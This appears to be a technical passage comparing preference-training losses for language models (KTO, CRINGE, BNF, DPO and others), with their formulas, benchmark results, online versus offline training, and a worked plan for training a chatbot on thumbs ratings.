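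### KTO's reference point

The main alternative to CRINGE for binary feedback is KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO measures how far training has changed the log-probability of a whole response:

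r = log p(response) − log p_ref(response)

As in DPO, p_ref comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss depends on the label:

good response: w_good × (1 − σ(beta × (r − z)))

bad response: w_bad × (1 − σ(beta × (z − r)))

The reference point z estimates the KL divergence between the current model and the frozen copy. To reduce the loss on a good response, training has to raise r above z. If an update makes many kinds of responses more probable, z rises too and the loss barely falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the model therefore has to learn what distinguishes the good response.

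Computing z exactly would require fresh samples from the model. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response and averaging r over these mismatched pairs, using zero if the average is negative. This estimate requires an extra pass through the model, and the gradient does not flow through z.

KTO pushes hardest on a response when r equals z, and less as r moves away from z in either direction. With beta at 0.1, the push falls to 42% of its maximum when r is 20 away from z and to 3% when r is 50 away. KTO therefore nearly stops training on responses that have moved far in the right direction, much as DPO does. It also has little effect on responses that have moved far in the wrong direction, where DPO and Pairwise CRINGE push hardest.

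Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO useful for noisy feedback because it can ignore examples that conflict with most of the data, which may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that it can also ignore examples that are difficult but correct, and suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data if the model underfits.

This protection is absent at the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy are identical. At that point r is zero for every response, so a mistaken thumbs down has its full effect. The effect weakens only if other examples make that response more probable. Binary CRINGE has no comparable protection.

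### How well KTO works

Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly tested KTO on preference pairs split into one good and one bad example. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest reported gain was on GSM8K, where a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. When KTO used only one response from each pair, the model still scored 50.0%.

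KTO also worked with very uneven data. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed up to 90% of the good responses, increased the weight on those that remained, and still matched or exceeded DPO with Llama-7B. They recommend choosing the weights so that

w_good × number of good responses = 1 to 1.5 × w_bad × number of bad responses

For toxicity, where avoiding bad replies matters more, they suggest that giving the bad responses more total weight may work better.

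The frozen copy takes about 16 GB of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. A version of KTO without it scored 47.5% on GSM8K, still above DPO, but was more sensitive to the weights.

Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with several losses, including CPO, a relative of DPO that adds a likelihood term and has no reference model. The paper also introduced BNF (bidirectional negative feedback), a loss for binary feedback. All the models below started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used data built from the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult user requests, judged by a language model.

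| Loss | Frozen copy needed | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 36.1% | 78.5% |
| DPO | yes | 62.2% | 70.5% |
| SimPO | no | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| BNF | yes | 52.1% | 77.0% |
| KTO | yes | 45.8% | 78.8% |
| CPO | no | 44.9% | 79.2% |

DPO improved answers to user requests far more than KTO did, but lowered the mathematics score by eight points. With Mistral-7B, the two losses were within three points of each other on both tests. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, found KTO behind DPO on one chat benchmark and ahead on another. KTO's large lead on GSM8K in the original paper therefore doesn't hold for every model or task.

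### BNF and the choice for binary feedback

BNF works token by token, like CRINGE, but measures each token against the frozen copy. Before division by the length of the response, its push on a bad token's logit starts at 1 − p_ref and shrinks in proportion to the token's probability. This prevents the runaway penalties that make unrestricted training on bad responses collapse.

BNF at first pushes less than CRINGE on predictable grammatical words, but much harder on words the model would hardly ever write. For the word "of" at a probability of 90%, BNF's first push is 0.10, compared with 0.95 for CRINGE in the earlier example. For "Sydney" at 64%, the figures are 0.36 and 0.73. The order reverses for "cheese" at 0.4%, where BNF starts at 0.996 and CRINGE at 0.007.

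Mao and colleagues also trained BNF after randomly removing one response from every pair. The Arena-Hard win rate fell from 52.1% to 48.4%, while GSM8K accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.1%. Removing responses also halved the data, so the lower win rate may not be due to the lack of pairs.

| Loss for binary feedback | Models in memory during training | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | the model | can shift probability to stray tokens |
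| Binary CRINGE | the model | penalises ordinary words, and can make text incoherent if good examples are scarce |
| KTO | the model and a frozen copy | can underfit difficult examples |
| BNF | the model and a frozen copy | untested above 9 billion parameters |

The evidence for KTO and BNF comes largely from split preference pairs. *Humanline* (2025) also splits DPO's pairs for KTO, and doubles the batch size so that both methods take the same number of steps. Thumbs ratings are messier, as BlenderBot 3's data showed. CRINGE has been tested on such feedback, though not against a competing loss. KTO and BNF apparently have not been tested on it.

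For most teams with binary feedback, KTO is a better starting point than CRINGE. More researchers have tested it, it explicitly limits drift, and it has a rule for setting its weights. CRINGE is worth trying when memory is limited or when the labels identify the faulty words, since KTO can only use labels on whole responses.

### Preference pairs and the likelihood term

DPO can make a preferred response less likely. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −100, and training changes the preferred one to −120 and the rejected one to −160. The margin grows from 0 to 40 and, with beta at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, but the model becomes about 485 million times less likely to write the preferred response. Chen and colleagues attribute this behaviour to DPO's focus on relative likelihood.

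Pang and colleagues saw the preferred solutions lose probability when they trained on mathematics with DPO. They therefore added a likelihood term:

loss = DPO loss + cross-entropy on the preferred response / its number of tokens

On the same pairs, accuracy after one round was 73.1% with this term and 61.8% without it. Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions before DPO did not help, since that model scored 60.3%. The preferred response apparently has to be reinforced during preference training, not only before it.

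Mao and colleagues suggest why mathematics is difficult for DPO. A correct and a wrong solution may differ in a single digit. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of 80% and the wrong one 5%, the correct solution is already 16 times as likely as the wrong one, but the log-probability margin is only 2.8. With beta at 0.1 and a reference margin of zero, DPO's gradient weight is still 86% of its initial value. Pairwise CRINGE has the same problem when tau is 10 and b is 0.

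The original CRINGE loss already included a likelihood term, cross-entropy on good responses. The gate in Pairwise CRINGE weakens this term as the margin grows, while Pang and colleagues' term stays active. Their result supports including a likelihood term, but they did not test CRINGE, so it doesn't show whether gating the term works better than keeping it active.

The term is not always useful. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, added it to DPO on mathematics problems and saw no benefit. They generated new solutions throughout training, and the preferred ones lost little probability even without it. CPO also includes the term and scored 17 points below DPO on Arena-Hard, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

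A team with preference pairs can reasonably start with DPO and record the log-probability of the preferred responses during training. If it falls steadily, especially on mathematics or code, the likelihood term is worth adding. Pairwise CRINGE and SimPO don't need memory for a frozen copy of the model. SimPO is easier to find in software, but it lost 22 points on GSM8K in Mao and colleagues' test with Llama 3.

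### When a reward model can label new outputs

A developer with a reward model or an automatic checker can generate the training responses only once (offline training), again after each full run (iterative training), or at every step from the latest model (online training). Lanchantin and colleagues compared these approaches using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their semi-online version, the response generator receives the latest weights every few steps.

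They tested mathematics, using a program to check the answers, and general requests, using a reward model to score the responses. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 problems, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
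| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Offline DPO also trained on the model's own responses, but only on those it wrote before training. Generating new responses with the updated model during training added 3.5 to 5 points in mathematics and about 22 points on general requests. Online DPO and GRPO differed by less than four points on both tests, so how often the model generated new responses mattered more here than the choice between these two losses.

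Fully online training may be unnecessary. On Math500, DPO scored 58.9% when the weights used to generate responses were updated every 100 steps, about the same as online DPO. On general requests, training with a 100-step interval was too unstable. Longer intervals let a developer generate many responses in parallel, which is more efficient. DPO also needs only two responses per prompt in each training step, whereas GRPO uses a larger group.

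The gains came with side effects. With the reward model, responses grew longer over time, although the length-controlled scores should correct for much of this. Training only on general requests also reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Combining both kinds of prompt in one run avoided this drop and scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

Training in whole rounds can also work. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, GSM8K accuracy was 73.1% after one round, 78.0% after two, 81.1% after three and 81.6% after four. They think the gains may have shrunk quickly partly because every round used the same problems. To check whether the second round helped only by adding data, they trained one round on twice as many pairs and got 74.8%, well below the 78.0% from two rounds.

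Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test CRINGE, but the loss doesn't require a full training run between batches of new responses. Binary losses can also use more of the data when bad outputs are rare. If 5% of responses are bad and the model writes eight per prompt, only about a third of prompts yield at least one good and one bad response. DPO has to skip the other prompts, while KTO and CRINGE can use every labelled response.

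### Independent tests of CRINGE

The Click paper by Zheng and colleagues appears to be the only published test from outside Meta that includes binary CRINGE. CRINGE did much worse than Director and Click on toxicity and had the worst perplexity. But in paired comparisons, crowdworkers found Click's reply more fluent 24% of the time and CRINGE's 19%, with the rest ties, and the difference was not statistically significant.

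No independent comparison of Pairwise CRINGE seems to exist, and no published experiment seems to compare either CRINGE loss with KTO or BNF. We can't rank these methods using results from separate papers, because the papers use different models, data and judges. For example, the AlpacaFarm win rates are against Davinci-003, while Ethayarajh and colleagues measured win rates against the responses in their own datasets.

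### Software support and later use

The CRINGE code was originally released in ParlAI, Meta's dialogue framework, whose last listed release includes the loss. Meta archived the repository on 3 November 2023, making it read-only. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* introduced Pairwise CRINGE less than two months later, when ParlAI was no longer maintained.

In April 2025, the *Preference Optimization* tutorial for fairseq2, Meta's newer training library, listed DPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, but not CRINGE. All four need pairs, so the recipe does not cover thumbs ratings. It offers the likelihood term for DPO but switches it off by default. The library may have changed since then, so the current documentation is worth checking, but anyone using CRINGE will probably have to write and test the loss themselves. Ethayarajh et al. and Mao et al. have published code for their binary losses.

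The training loop from the Pairwise CRINGE paper has lasted better than its loss. Pang et al. and Lanchantin et al. both cite that paper for iterative DPO. Jing Xu, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jason Weston, who worked on the original CRINGE paper, also worked on the 2025 comparison, which used fairseq2 and tested only DPO, GRPO and combinations of them. This is good evidence that the group turned to other losses, but weaker evidence that those losses are better, since convenience and the popularity of DPO could also explain the choice.

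### A team with 50,000 thumbs ratings

Suppose a team has an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with 25,000 replies rated thumbs up, 25,000 rated thumbs down and no preference pairs. If its users resemble BlenderBot 3's, outside judges would consider about 12,000 of the disliked replies good, so cleaning the labels is more urgent than choosing a loss.

1. Set aside all ratings from a tenth of the users for testing, so that no user's habits appear in both training and test data.
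2. Pay people to label about 2,000 replies carefully, including many with a thumbs down. On BlenderBot 3's data, a similar number of such labels trained a slightly better classifier than about 80,000 clicks.
3. Train a classifier on the paid labels and the clicks, and use it to remove doubtful examples. With a perfect classifier and BlenderBot 3's error rates, about 20,000 good and 11,000 bad replies would remain.
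4. Train three models from the same starting point: supervised fine-tuning on the good replies, KTO on both kinds, and binary CRINGE on both kinds.
5. Have people compare each model's replies with those of the fine-tuned model on 400 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which.

For KTO, the recommended balance means giving each bad reply 1.2 to 1.8 times the weight of a good one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest starting with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times DPO's usual default. For CRINGE, trying k = 5 with alpha values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 would cover most of the range between the settings in the 2022 and 2023 papers. The lower alpha values are safer to start with because many of the remaining negatives may be acceptable replies.

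With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points, so a model must win about 55% of them to be clearly better than plain fine-tuning. If neither KTO nor CRINGE reaches that, the team should keep the fine-tuned model, which is simpler and less likely to be damaged by bad labels. If both do, KTO is the better choice because its code is easier to maintain, unless CRINGE also beats it in a direct comparison.

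The team can then use the classifier to train the chosen model further with DPO. The model writes several replies to each new prompt, the classifier scores them, and the team pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, generating new replies every few steps. Before doing this, the team should check the classifier against people's judgements of the chosen model's replies, because the original ratings were of an older model's replies.
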